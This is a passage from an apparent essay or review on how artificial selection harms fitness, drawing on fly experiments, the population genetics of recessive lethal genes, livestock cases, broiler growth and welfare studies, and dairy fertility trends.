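Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, reached a similar conclusion from unselected flies. They let individual flies compete for mates in vials, counted more than 90,000 offspring and measured the parents' wings. Fitness fell with the squared distance from the average wing shape, mainly among males. But 29 flies that lacked some of the wing's cross-veins, a far more drastic defect, were no less fit than the rest. The lower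 fitness therefore probably came from other effects of the genes that shape the wing.

If so, a limit on the trait's total change is only a rough safeguard. A population that has moved further has usually accumulated more genes with bad side effects, but the flies selected to survive drying out showed that populations can move the same distance through different genes. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* notes that under selection on a single trait, an animal's chance of becoming a parent depends almost entirely on that trait, so genes with serious drawbacks can spread.

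One of Latter and Robertson's downward lines shows that much of the harm from selection can be reversed while most of the gain remains. After ten generations of selection for fewer abdominal bristles, the line's competitive index was 0.54. Ten generations of relaxed selection raised the index to 1.05, while the flies regained only 1.3 of the 12.5 bristles they had lost. The line carried a lethal gene, but losing it could explain at most a 6% rise in the index. Most of the recovery probably came from the decline of other harmful genes that had hitchhiked with the genes for bristle number.

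A trait that stays where it is after selection stops may still come with a large loss of fitness. When Latter and Robertson relaxed selection on their abdominal bristle lines at generation 5, the flies lost between 23% and 34% of their gain. When they relaxed it at generation 10, the loss was only 7% to 13%, although most of the lines were by then less fit. Latter found the same pattern in his main line, which lost 43% of its gain over 25 generations if selection stopped at generation 16, but only 13% if it stopped at generation 33, when sterility was much worse. By then every fly in the line carried only the harmful version of some genes, so natural selection had no better version to favour.

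For the same reason, bringing a trait back does not necessarily repair the damage. Latter compared three populations with nearly the same average bristle number. The first had reached it after six generations of selection and had 68% of the founders' competitive index. The other two, which had gone further and then drifted back under relaxed selection, had 53% and 38%. The estimates are imprecise, but the population at 38% also had significantly fewer offspring per fertile pair than the first. A total limit should therefore apply to the furthest point the population ever reaches.

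Latter also selected one line for 10 generations, let it breed freely for 48, and then selected it for another 31. Its females averaged more than 10 bristles, compared with eight in the continuously selected line at generation 33. Only 3% of its pairs were sterile, against 20%, and its fertile pairs averaged 127 offspring, against 107. Its competitive index was still only 22% of the founders', against 17%. The 48-generation break may have given natural selection time to remove some of the harmful genes before they spread to the whole line, but Latter reports only one such line.

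## Harmful genes that selection keeps in the population

Natural selection quickly removes a gene that harms every animal inheriting it. A harmful recessive gene is harder to remove because carriers, the animals with only one copy, stay healthy. If that one copy also improves the target trait, the breeder sees only the carriers' good scores and keeps choosing them as parents. A gene that kills or sterilizes animals with two copies can then become common.

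### How common a lethal gene can become

Embryos with two copies of a recessive lethal allele die, so every living animal has one copy or none. If selection is so strict that all parents are carriers, a quarter of their embryos inherit two copies and die, half inherit one, and a quarter inherit none. Two thirds of the survivors are then carriers, so the allele's frequency among them is one third. Stronger selection cannot raise it further. This ceiling always applies to a recessive lethal, whereas the 1/p bound soon stops restricting an ordinary allele.

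Selection is usually less extreme. Let x be the allele's frequency among surviving animals, and suppose a carrier is 1 + s times as likely as a non-carrier to become a parent. Carriers make up 2x of the population, so the allele's frequency among the parents is:

y = x(1 + s) / (1 + 2xs)

If the parents mate at random, a share y² of their embryos die, and the frequency among the survivors is y/(1 + y). Substituting the first expression into the second gives:

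next x = x(1 + s) / (1 + x(1 + 3s))

The frequency stops changing when 1 + x(1 + 3s) equals 1 + s, which happens at:

x = s / (1 + 3s)

As s grows, this approaches one third. The advantage s is roughly i × a/σ, where a is how much one copy adds to the target trait. The table gives the equilibrium for an allele that adds half a standard deviation. The last two columns use exact areas under the normal curve instead of the approximation for s.

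| Proportion selected (p) | Approximate s | Frequency by the formula | Exact frequency | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 24% | 27% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 18% | 19% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.17 | 11% | 11% | 1% |

The approximation gets worse as the allele's effect grows. For an allele that adds 1.5 standard deviations, the formula gives 29% at p = 20%, but the exact frequency is close to the ceiling of 33%.

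Keeping half the animals instead of a tenth lowers the allele's frequency by less than a third. Deaths fall by more than half, because an embryo dies only if it inherits two copies. But the gentler programme takes longer to reach the same gain. The next table uses the earlier example of raising a target trait by three standard deviations at a heritability of 0.3, with the lethal allele starting at a frequency of 1%. The last column gives total deaths over the whole programme as a share of the embryos conceived in one generation.

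| Proportion selected (p) | Generations | Final frequency | Embryos dying at the end | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 15% | 3% | 12% |
| 80% | 28.6 | 9% | 1% | 9% |

The gently selected herd ends in better condition, but almost as many embryos have died along the way.

### When carriers also pay a price

Gentle selection has a stronger case if carriers are slightly unhealthy themselves. Suppose they leave only 1 − c times as many offspring as other parents. Their overall advantage is then (1 + s)(1 − c), and the allele can spread only if this is more than 1. In terms of selection intensity, the condition is:

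i > (σ/a) × c/(1 − c)

If carriers leave 20% fewer offspring and the allele again adds half a standard deviation, the allele can become common only if i exceeds 0.5. This means the breeder must keep less than about 70% of the animals, or about 65% if calculated exactly. The allele's frequency settles at about 10% when the breeder keeps 50% of the animals, and at about 25% when the breeder keeps 10%. Mild selection here prevents the harm instead of postponing it, because other genes can supply the gain.

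If the allele doesn't harm carriers, the threshold is zero and even very weak selection spreads it. A breeder who wanted to stay below the threshold would need to know how much the allele harms carriers. Madalena and Robertson (1975), in *Population structure in artificial selection*, complained that no experiment had yet measured a lethal gene's effects on both fitness and the selected trait, in the selected line and in the population the line came from.

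### Lethal genes in selected flies

The clearest early case is a line in *The effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness* whose fitness roughly doubled once selection for fewer abdominal bristles stopped. Latter and Robertson estimated that 38% of its third chromosomes carried the same lethal gene after ten generations at p = 20%. The standard error was 7 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with the ceiling of 33%. The other three abdominal bristle lines had no lethal gene at high frequency on either of the two chromosomes tested.

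When selection stops, s is zero and the equation reduces to x/(1 + x), so 1/x rises by one each generation. An allele with a frequency of one third falls to one thirteenth, or about 8%, in ten generations, as Latter and Robertson also calculated. The fall to 2% then takes another 37 generations, because by then nearly all the copies are in healthy carriers.

The lethal gene contributed little to the reduction in bristles that the experimenters were selecting for. When selection was relaxed, the line regained only about a tenth of the bristles it had lost, and the gene's decline probably explains most of that recovery.

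A gene that causes sterility can become even more common than one that kills, particularly if it affects only one sex. In one of the short-winged lines, 20 of 35 females produced fewer than ten offspring each, and 16 of those produced none. The other 15 females and most of the males bred vigorously. Latter and Robertson suspected that a single gene made females with two copies sterile, and estimated its frequency at about 70%. Such a gene can reach a frequency of at most 75%, which happens when every father has two copies and every fertile mother has one, so that half of the daughters are sterile.

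Madalena and Robertson selected flies for fewer bristles on the side of the thorax, always keeping one fly in five. They found the same lethal gene in eight lines, at an average frequency of 33%, which is the frequency expected if all the selected parents are carriers. One copy removed 1.8 bristles, while the standard deviation among flies with the same genotype in these lines was about one bristle. Most of the eight lines descended from crosses that included an earlier affected line, so they are not independent cases, but the gene did turn up independently in one large line and one small one. A search of about 100 chromosomes from the founding population found no copies, so the gene must have been rare at the start.

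Madalena and Robertson concluded that the same gene probably caused both the lethality and the change in bristle number. If the lethal had spread only because it sat next to a useful bristle gene, recombination should eventually have produced chromosomes with the useful gene alone, and lines with those chromosomes should have responded more to selection than the rest. Instead, the small line that responded most was the one that still carried the lethal.

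A lethal gene of this kind also slows selection on other genes. Two thirds of the surviving flies are carriers, and non-carriers have almost no chance of being selected. A breeder who keeps 20% of all surviving flies therefore keeps 30% of the carriers, which lowers the selection intensity on the remaining genes from 1.40 to 1.16.

The main lethal gene can also keep other lethals in the population. If every parent has one chromosome with the main lethal and one without it, any survivor must have inherited one of each. A second lethal close by on either chromosome then never appears in two copies, so natural selection cannot act against it. Madalena and Robertson found three more lethals in the same third of the chromosome, at frequencies of 16 to 32% in the lines that had them. Two of the three had no detectable effect on bristles.

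### Old genes, new mutations and cheating chromosomes

In the long-term bristle experiment with different selection strengths, Frankham and colleagues also found six lines with recessive lethals that appreciably affected bristle number. These lines were unusually variable, lost much of their gain under relaxed selection and responded strongly when selection was reversed. Six cases are too few to compare four selection strengths usefully, and the lines in which Latter, Madalena and Robertson measured lethal frequencies all kept 20% of the flies as parents. The claim that gentler selection would have kept lethals rarer therefore rests on the mathematics.

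Lethals kept appearing throughout Yoo's much longer experiment. Tests around generation 15 found ten lethals at frequencies of about 5% or more, only one of which was found again later. Tests around generation 40 found ten that the first tests had not detected. The five most common of these were still present at generation 79, along with 15 more that were presumably new. Most of the important later lethals probably arose by mutation during the experiment.

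Mutation can introduce lethal mutations even when the founders carry none. In *Response to selection from new mutation and effective size*, experimenters started with genetically uniform flies, so almost any lasting response to selection had to come from new mutations. After 40 generations, most of the response in each line came from one or two mutations with large effects. Five of the ten mutations that the researchers studied individually were lethal.

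New mutations weaken the case for selecting slowly. A breeder who keeps half the animals needs about 1.75 times as many generations to make the same gain as one who keeps a fifth, and every extra generation brings another chance of a harmful mutation. If the gentler breeder also has more parents, harmful mutations can arise in more animals.

Some lethals become common for reasons unrelated to the breeder's goal. Five other fly lines had long been selected for more bristles on the back of the thorax. Four of them carried a total of ten lethals, at frequencies of 6 to 36%, and none measurably affected the number of bristles. In one line, the most common lethal was associated with distorted inheritance in males.

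Segregation Distorter is a group of genes that carrier males pass on to far more than half of their offspring. Its frequency in nature stays below 5%, but Dominguez, Albornoz and Gutierrez (1993) report in *The segregation distorter SD complex and the accumulation of deleterious genes* that it had reached 30 to 50% in two selected strains, and that lethal and female-sterile genes had accumulated near it. I see no reason why gentler selection would have stopped a chromosome that spreads through biased inheritance, and a slower programme gives it more generations to spread.

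### Livestock

*Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock* (Derks and Steensma, 2021) lists 18 similar cases in farm animals, in which one copy of an allele has an advantage and two copies usually do harm. In several sheep breeds, ewes with one copy of certain fertility genes have larger litters, while ewes with two copies are infertile. In Belgian Blue cattle, one copy of a damaged *MRC2* gene adds muscle, but two copies cause stunted growth, an abnormal skull and a crooked tail. A quarter of the breed were carriers, so with random mating about one calf in 64 would inherit two copies.

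The best-documented case may be a missing stretch of DNA in Nordic Red dairy cattle. In *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (2014), Kadri, Sahana and colleagues scanned the genomes of 10,099 bulls for regions linked to their daughters' fertility. They traced the strongest signal to this deletion, which removes four genes. Carriers made up 13% of Danish Red, 23% of Swedish Red and 32% of Finnish Red cattle.

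If the deletion were harmless, nearly 100 of the 4,407 Finnish and Swedish animals checked should have had two copies, but none did. Kadri and colleagues used breeding records to compare matings between known carrier families with other matings, and estimated that about a fifth of embryos with two copies died within 35 days of insemination and about four fifths within 150 days. A farmer would usually notice only that a cow had failed to stay pregnant.

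The researchers looked for a benefit that could explain such high frequencies and found that carriers' genes were associated with considerably higher milk yield. They could not tell whether the deletion itself raises yield or lies close to something that does. If the Finnish frequency is an equilibrium, the formula gives an s of about 0.31. Halving the strength of selection would then lower the share of carriers from 32% to 21%, and embryo deaths from about 3.6% to 1.4%. This calculation is only an illustration, because dairy breeders select bulls and cows very differently and a few popular bulls may have spread the deletion.

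Chance could plausibly explain why many lethal alleles persist in livestock, without any advantage to carriers. *Loss of function mutations in essential genes cause embryonic lethality in pigs* reports that several lethal alleles stayed at fairly stable frequencies between 2012 and 2018, even though breeders were selecting for larger litters. It found a strong advantage only for carriers of the most common allele, who lost fewer piglets and had leaner carcasses. Stable frequencies over a few years are weak evidence of an advantage, because a lethal allele at 5% takes five generations to fall to 4% if carriers have no advantage.

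There is better evidence that another lethal mutation in pigs benefits its carriers. *Balancing selection on a recessive lethal deletion with pleiotropic effects* describes a deletion that 10.8% of pigs in one population carried. Carriers were lighter at birth but then ate more and grew faster, while fetuses with two copies died in mid to late pregnancy. The deletion probably affects growth through one gene and survival through a neighbouring gene.

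The halothane gene in pigs, named after an anaesthetic that triggers its effects, kills less predictably. One copy of the harmful version makes the meat leaner. Pigs with two copies can overheat and die under stress, such as transport to slaughter, and their meat is often pale, soft and watery. The harmful version was common in the muscular Piétrain breed, and *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production* describes how it entered commercial herds when breeders used Piétrain boars to reduce back fat. Because pigs with two copies can survive to breed, the ceiling of one third does not apply.

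According to *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome*, half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at American packing plants used to carry at least one copy of the gene. After a DNA test let breeders identify carriers, the share of carriers among dead and immobile pigs fell to about 5% by 2006. The gene is now scarce in most commercial breeds, but *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found a frequency of 21% in Krškopolje pigs, which had probably acquired it through crosses with German Landrace.

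## Meat chickens: decades of selection for growth

Unlike the traits caused by the lethal genes above, growth in broilers, the chickens bred for meat, depends on many genes. Breeders have selected for it since the 1940s, when they crossed the winning lines of a competition called the Chicken of Tomorrow to make the first commercial broilers. Researchers have maintained some old strains without further selection, so they can raise 1950s chickens alongside modern ones.

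### Genes and feed

*Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) describes a trial that raised a 1957 strain and the 2001 version of Ross 308, a widely used commercial strain, on feed typical of each year. The birds' average weights at 42 days were:

| Strain | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 539 g | 578 g |
| 2001 | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

Breeders have produced a bird that can use rich feed, which the old strain mostly cannot. Modern feed added only 39 grams to the old strain but 546 grams to the new one. The share of the gain due to genes therefore depends on whether the strain or the feed is changed first. Changing the strain accounts for 74% of the total gain on the old feed and 98% on the new feed.

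The University of Alberta reports a similar comparison of three strains. At 56 days, birds from strains unselected since 1957 and 1978 averaged 905 and 1,808 grams, while Ross 308 birds from 2005 averaged 4,202 grams. The birds' proportions also changed. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that the main breast muscle makes up about 9% of body mass at five weeks in a strain unselected since the 1950s and nearly 18% in a modern one.

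### How strong was the selection?

Breeding companies rarely publish the proportion of birds they keep for breeding. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) partly blame broilers' problems on high selection intensity in their review, *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. They also say that commercial selection has been less intense than selection in experiments.

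A rough calculation supports the second statement, at least for growth. In the Alberta comparison, weight rose by about 3.2% a year between 1957 and 2005. Rauw and colleagues put the heritability of growth at about 40%. If the standard deviation of weight is 15% of the mean and a generation takes one year, weight rose by about 0.22 standard deviations per generation, which requires a selection intensity of about 0.54. A breeder who selected only on weight could achieve that by keeping the heaviest two thirds of the birds. If the standard deviation were 10% of the mean, the breeder would have to keep the heaviest half.

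Companies almost certainly keep far fewer. A hen can have 120 offspring a year and a male close to 1,000, so breeders have many birds to choose from. But they select for several traits at once, which weakens selection on each one. The calculation also does not account for inbreeding.

Broiler records are therefore much better for testing the effect of total change than the effect of selection pressure per generation, which they test poorly. On a proportional scale, with a standard deviation of 15%, the birds changed by about ten standard deviations in 48 years. After that much change, the quadratic cost model with C = 0.1 predicts that they would have less than 1% of their original fitness.

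### Legs, hearts and hungry parents

*Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers* (Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues, 1994) compared the 1957 strain with a commercial strain from 1991. Rauw and colleagues report that 9.7% of the modern birds died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of the old ones. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the end of the shinbone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the old ones. The modern strain did not descend from the old one, so some of the difference may have existed before selection.

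Fast growth also strains the heart. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that muscle came to grow faster than the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. One result is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often accompanies heart failure. Farmers once saw it mainly at high altitude, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 it has also appeared at sea level. Not every fast-growing bird develops it, and in 2026 *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautioned against inferring that rapid growth inevitably causes circulatory failure.

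The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth, but they have to live long enough to breed. Hens that become too heavy are less fertile, and their ovaries tend to release eggs erratically, which produces double yolks and eggs without shells. Farmers therefore ration the birds' feed. Selection for growth has also increased their appetite, so they go hungry.

According to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, breeding hens' feed has been rationed more strictly as growth potential has risen, and this rationing and selection for leaner birds have together cut the hens' body fat by about half in 30 years. A trial that follows only the birds sold for meat would not detect this side effect.

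### Competition for resources

Rauw and colleagues explain such side effects with the resource allocation theory, which Goddard and Beilharz proposed in 1977. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, so whatever it uses for growth is unavailable for reproduction or fighting disease. The amounts used for each process add up to the total supply, but the components of fitness multiply, so an animal capable of producing large litters has a fitness of zero if it dies before breeding.

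Suppose an animal has 10 units to divide between two components of fitness, and its fitness is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. Moving one unit to the favoured component gives 6 × 4 = 24, a loss of 4%. Moving two gives 21, a loss of 16%, and moving four gives 9, a loss of 64%. Doubling the shift quadruples the loss, as in the quadratic cost model.

More feed can offset the loss. If the animal had 12 units and put seven into the favoured component and five into the other, its fitness would be 7 × 5 = 35. But breeders often select for more production and less feed at the same time, as Rauw and Gomez-Raya point out in *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* (2015). They give the example of young sows, whose appetite fell under selection for lean growth while their litters became larger.

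The theory only partly fits broilers. An energy shortage cannot explain why breeding hens lay better on less feed. The theory can explain ascites if oxygen counts as the scarce resource, but it becomes hard to refute if anything can count as the scarce resource.

Rauw and colleagues also claim that a population may lack the time to adapt if breeders seek change too rapidly. If this is right, gentler selection should do less harm for the same growth. Testing this would require breeding two lines from the same founders to the same weight at different speeds, and commercial records contain no such comparison.

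### The Virginia lines

For more than 50 generations, Paul Siegel and colleagues at Virginia Tech selected one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. The high line developed many of the problems of commercial broilers. Rauw and colleagues report that 17.1% of the high line's eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% of the low line's.

Selection changed appetite especially strongly. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks, low-line chicks could take 150% more than they ate voluntarily, while high-line chicks could take no more. Damaging a part of the brain that controls hunger made low-line hens obese but not high-line hens, which suggests that the high-line hens' sense of fullness had already stopped working properly.

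Selection for small size in the low line caused health problems. Some chicks have so little appetite that they starve with feed in front of them, and some hens never begin to lay. These birds leave no offspring, which may help explain why the low line has almost stopped responding to selection.

Harm in both directions would be expected if the founders were near an optimum. The simplest version of the resource theory does not easily explain it, since a bird that uses fewer resources for growth should have more left for everything else. However, the experiment has only one line in each direction, and many of the published comparisons are between the high and low lines rather than against an unselected control, so they cannot show which line has changed.

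### Does harm rise steadily or jump?

The best evidence on this comes from a trial at the University of Guelph in Canada. Santos, Widowski and colleagues (2022, *In pursuit of a better broiler*) raised 7,216 birds from 14 strains in similar pens on the same type of feed. They divided the strains into four groups by growth rate and tested the birds shortly before they were expected to reach each of two target weights, about 2.1 and 3.2 kilograms. The expected ages at these weights were 34 and 48 days for the conventional birds, and 48 and 62 days for the others.

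In one test, the researchers put a low barrier between the feed and the water and counted how often each bird crossed it in five hours. In the other, they stood birds in shallow warm water and timed how long each bird took to lie down, stopping after ten minutes. Lame birds cross less often and lie down sooner.

| Group | Daily gain (g) | Crossings at the same age | Crossings near 3.2 kg | Seconds standing near 2.1 kg | Seconds standing near 3.2 kg |
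|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66.0–68.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 500 | 350 |
| Fastest of the slower strains | 53.5–55.5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 391 | 378 |
| Moderate | 50.2–51.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 411 | 422 |
| Slowest | 43.6–47.7 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 490 | 480 |

Crossings fell steadily as growth rate rose, with no sign of a sharper drop among the fastest-growing birds. At the same age, the slowest-growing group crossed 2.4 times more than the moderate group, which grew about 5 grams a day faster. The conventional birds crossed 2.6 times less than the next-fastest group, but grew about 13 grams a day faster. The loss in crossings per extra gram of daily growth was therefore greatest among the slow-growing birds, the opposite of what the quadratic model predicts.

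Weight explains part of this difference. At the same age, the conventional birds were more than a kilogram heavier than the slowest-growing ones. The differences were smaller between birds of similar weight, which is a fairer comparison. The matching was imperfect, since the slowest-growing group was still the lightest. A bird may also cross less often because it is less inclined to walk.

In the standing test, by contrast, conventional birds near the lower target weight stood as long as the slowest-growing ones. Two weeks later, the conventional birds tested lay down 150 seconds sooner than in the first test, while the other groups had hardly changed. Leg strength in fast-growing birds may therefore decline sharply late in life, though the conventional birds also gained proportionally more weight between the tests.

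Near the higher target weight, foot sores were more common only in conventional birds, whereas hock burns were more common in both of the two fastest-growing groups. Wet litter contributes to both, and fast-growing birds eat more and so produce more droppings. Because one measure declined steadily and these two jumped at different growth rates, the trial provides no single growth rate below which birds are safe.

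The Guelph study also doesn't show what happens at much slower growth. *An analysis of the welfare of fast-growing and slower-growing strains of broiler* (Nicol, Abeyesinghe and Chang, 2024) lists daily gains of about 18 grams for Light Sussex, a traditional breed, and 4 grams for junglefowl, the chicken's wild relatives. Even the slowest Guelph group grew more than twice as fast as the Light Sussex.

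The conventional birds' large breasts shift their weight forward and make walking harder, so growth rate may not be the direct cause of their trouble walking. Their shinbones were at least as strong as those of slower-growing strains. WATTAgNet's trade article *The poultry industry reacts to landmark welfare report* summarized the wider Guelph project as linking poor welfare to fast growth combined with high breast yield. Slowing growth while still breeding for larger breasts might therefore do little for the birds' welfare.

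### Slower-growing birds on farms

Nicol and colleagues reviewed 63 papers, most of which compared fast-growing and slower-growing strains. In studies that kept both under similar conditions, they estimated that the fast-growing birds' death rate was 1.69 to 2.16 times that of the slower-growing birds. The fast-growing birds also scored 0.65 points worse on a scale of walking ability. Nicol and colleagues concluded that growth rate generally, but not always, predicted welfare problems.

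*Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* describes one exception. In a comparison of three fast-growing strains, all gaining 63 grams a day, with a strain gaining 46, only two of the fast strains had higher mortality than the slower one. In *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health*, a trial of six strains, the slowest-growing strain had the highest mortality, up to 12.5% in crowded pens. Most of these deaths occurred in the first ten days, probably because that batch of chicks was of uneven quality. Among older birds, the only significant difference was that Ross 308 died more often than one of the slower strains.

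Studies of commercial flocks include more birds but are less controlled. *Mortality risk on farm and during transport* (Forseth, Moe and colleagues, 2023) used Norwegian records of 64.7 million birds to compare Ross 308 with the slower-growing Hubbard JA787. According to other research, the risk of death after the first week is about twice as high in Ross 308.

The Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues, August 2026) found no such gap. It followed 33 flocks on eight farms and examined 2,508 dead birds. After the first week, 2.17% of the slower-growing Rustic Gold birds died, compared with 2.31% of Ross 308 at low density and 1.92% at high density. But the Rustic Gold birds lived about a week longer, so the death rate per day of life was roughly 10 to 35% higher in Ross 308. The study did not test whether that difference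 was significant.

The causes of death were consistent with overworked hearts. Among the dead birds, 34 to 35% of Ross 308 had enlarged hearts and 8 to 10% had ascites, compared with 20% and 5% of Rustic Gold. Rustic Gold had more kidney disease and more inflammation of the abdominal lining. No farm kept both strains, so management could explain some of these differences.

Good management can also keep lameness low in fast-growing birds. On the higher-welfare British farms in *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, about 1% of birds of either type were clearly lame in their final week, though the slower-growing birds still had fewer deaths. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* reports that Dutch farms that switched to slower-growing breeds had lower mortality and used antibiotics less often,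 but these farms also gave the birds more space.

Nobody outside the breeding companies knows how strongly slower-growing strains were selected, although these strains are sometimes taken as a model of gentle breeding. They differ from faster-growing strains in that their growth has changed less. Their better health is therefore evidence for limiting the total change in growth, but they are less productive. Nicol and colleagues list about 1.4 kilograms of feed per kilogram of gain for Ross 308 at 35 days, and about 1.9 for many slower strains at 56 days.

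### Better legs in heavier birds

How far selection has moved the birds from the old strain does not determine the costs either, because some costs fell while growth kept increasing. When researchers repeated the comparison with the 1957 strain using 2001 birds, 3.6% of the modern birds died within 42 days, according to Hill, compared with 9.7% of the 1991 birds. Mortality in the old strain was about 2% both times. The modern birds' weight at 56 days rose from 3.11 kilograms to 3.95 between the two comparisons. The extra deaths per kilogram gained since 1957 therefore fell from about 3.2 percentage points to 0.5. The two modern strains came from different companies, so these figures do not track one population over time.

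Aviagen, the company that breeds Ross 308, has made a more direct comparison. It kept three lines unselected from 1972 and raised them beside the 2005 lines descended from them. At 42 days, the modern birds weighed 2,595 grams and the old ones 1,216 grams. Mortality was 4.2% among the modern birds and 3.9% among the old ones, while 75% of the modern birds and 68% of the old ones had good leg health. Hill also cites evidence that leg traits got worse until breeders began selecting for them.

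These results come from a company, and by its own measure a quarter of the modern birds still lacked good legs. Nicol and colleagues judge that breeding for health has had only a limited effect on the welfare of fast-growing strains. Santos and colleagues cite recent estimates that 14 to 30% of fast-growing broilers have moderate to severe difficulty walking. The company's results and these assessments can both be right, since leg health may have improved and still be poor.

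The Aviagen figures are nevertheless evidence against the idea that growth and leg problems must rise together. Weight more than doubled while leg health improved slightly, which could not happen if each added kilogram did a fixed amount of harm to the legs. Hunger in the breeding birds is harder to remove through selection, because the appetite that makes rationing necessary also helps their offspring grow.

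## Dairy cattle: fertility fell, then recovered under stronger selection

Dairy breeders also improved a neglected trait while production kept rising, and they left better records than the broiler companies. For decades they selected mainly for milk yield, and cows became less fertile. They then added fertility to the breeding goal, and from 2009 DNA testing let them select much faster. Because the goal changed before selection became stronger, we can partly separate the effects of the two changes.

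### Forty years of selection for milk

Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that the average Holstein, the main American dairy breed, gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004. Cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive in 2004 than in 1964. Both trends were almost straight lines, so each extra 1,000 kg of milk came with about six days' delay throughout the period. The correlated response formula predicts a constant ratio between delay and milk yield, whereas the quadratic model predicts that the delay per extra kilogram should have grown as yields rose.

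The University of Minnesota stopped selecting one line of Holsteins in 1964 and kept selecting another for milk under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Poor management therefore can't be the main reason for the decline in fertility. There was only one line of each kind, but chance is unlikely to have made the selected line match the national trend.

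Ma and colleagues also compared the two lines' DNA with that of modern Holsteins. About 40% of the genetic markers they tested had changed in frequency by at least ten percentage points. The regions that selection had affected contained or lay near 198 genes known to affect fertility. In those regions, gene versions that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower fertility. Ma and colleagues attribute this to hitchhiking, though single genes that affect both traits would produce the same pattern. They found no gene version that selection had spread to every animal, so breeders could still select for the more fertile versions. In Latter's flies, by contrast, some harmful versions had replaced every alternative.

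The genetic correlation behind the decline is modest, but its effects added up over the decades, as in the Danish pigs. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an American estimate of −0.18 between protein yield and daughter pregnancy rate, the share of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. Across several studies, the average correlation between protein yield and conception at first insemination was −0.37. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found correlations close to zero between conception rate and milk yield, and suggests that good feeding and management may explain the difference.

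### When countries added fertility to the goal

Norway added fertility to its breeding goal in the early 1970s and health later that decade, according to *Level-biases in estimated breeding values*. Sweden introduced its first combined index in 1975. It covered 13 traits (Lindhe 1999, *Selection indices for dairy cattle including fitness traits*), including female fertility (Lindhdé and Philipsson 2018, *The Scandinavian experience of including reproductive traits in Breeding Programmes*).

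The United States added fertility to its national index much later. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline* describes an index that focused on production until 1994. That year the index, called Net Merit, added udder health and productive life, which measures how long a cow stays in the milking herd. It added fertility in 2003.

If the breeding goal matters, fertility should have declined less in the Nordic countries, as it did in Norway. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that fertility declined worldwide between 1985 and 2005, but that in the Norwegian Red breed, the calving interval (the time from one calf to the next) and the share of cows that farmers culled for infertility stayed roughly constant.

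But Norwegian cows also give less milk. British Cattle Breeders Club's *The successful balance between health and production* lists an average of 7,377 kg per cow in Norway, compared with 8,430 kg in England and Wales. Part of Norway's success could therefore come from raising yield less. That explanation fits Sweden, Denmark and Finland less well, because their cows average more than 9,500 kg under a shared index that gives half its weight to health and fertility. These averages combine all breeds, however. Even with an early start, the estimated genetic trend in the number of inseminations a cow needs was still unfavourable in Swedish Red cattle.

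The American figures show when the decline stopped. Norman, Wright and colleagues analysed nearly 20 million inseminations in *Reproductive status of Holstein and Jersey cows in the United States* (2009). The non-return rate in the table is the share of cows not inseminated again within 70 days.

| Year | Conception at first insemination | Non-return rate, first insemination | Calving interval (days) |
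|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 34% | 54% | 410 |
| 1999 | 30% | 54% | 428 |
| 2001 | 27% | 51% | 428 |
| 2003 | 32% | 49% | 425 |
| 2006 | 31% | 47% | 422 |

Fertility began to recover in about 2002, seven years before genomic selection and a year before the index included fertility. Selection for productive life is a plausible genetic cause, because farmers cull cows that fail to conceive. Norman and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of −0.59 between productive life and the number of days from calving to conception. Bulls that farmers chose under the 1994 index would have had daughters producing milk by about 1997.

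After 2001 the conception rate rose while the non-return rate kept falling, so the non-return rate alone would not have shown the recovery. A cow also counts as a non-return if she dies or the farmer sells her. The Norwegian evidence is partly based on non-return rates, although *Reproductive performance of Norwegian cattle from 1985 to 2005* describes the country's records as very reliable, because the breeding organization pays technicians and vets for each insemination they register.

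### How genomic selection raised the pressure

Before 2009 breeders usually waited for a bull's daughters to produce milk before they used him widely. Genomic selection instead predicts a calf's merit from its DNA, by comparison with animals that already have records. American cattle breeders received the first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. By 2021, according to CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics*, 71% of inseminations in American dairy herds used bulls with no milking daughters. (CDCB, the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, runs the national evaluations.)

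*Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) reports that García-Ruiz and colleagues measured the early effects in 2016. They found that the average age of a Holstein bull's father at the bull's birth fell from about seven years to about two and a half. Yearly genetic gain rose up to twofold for production and up to fourfold for traits of low heritability, such as fertility.

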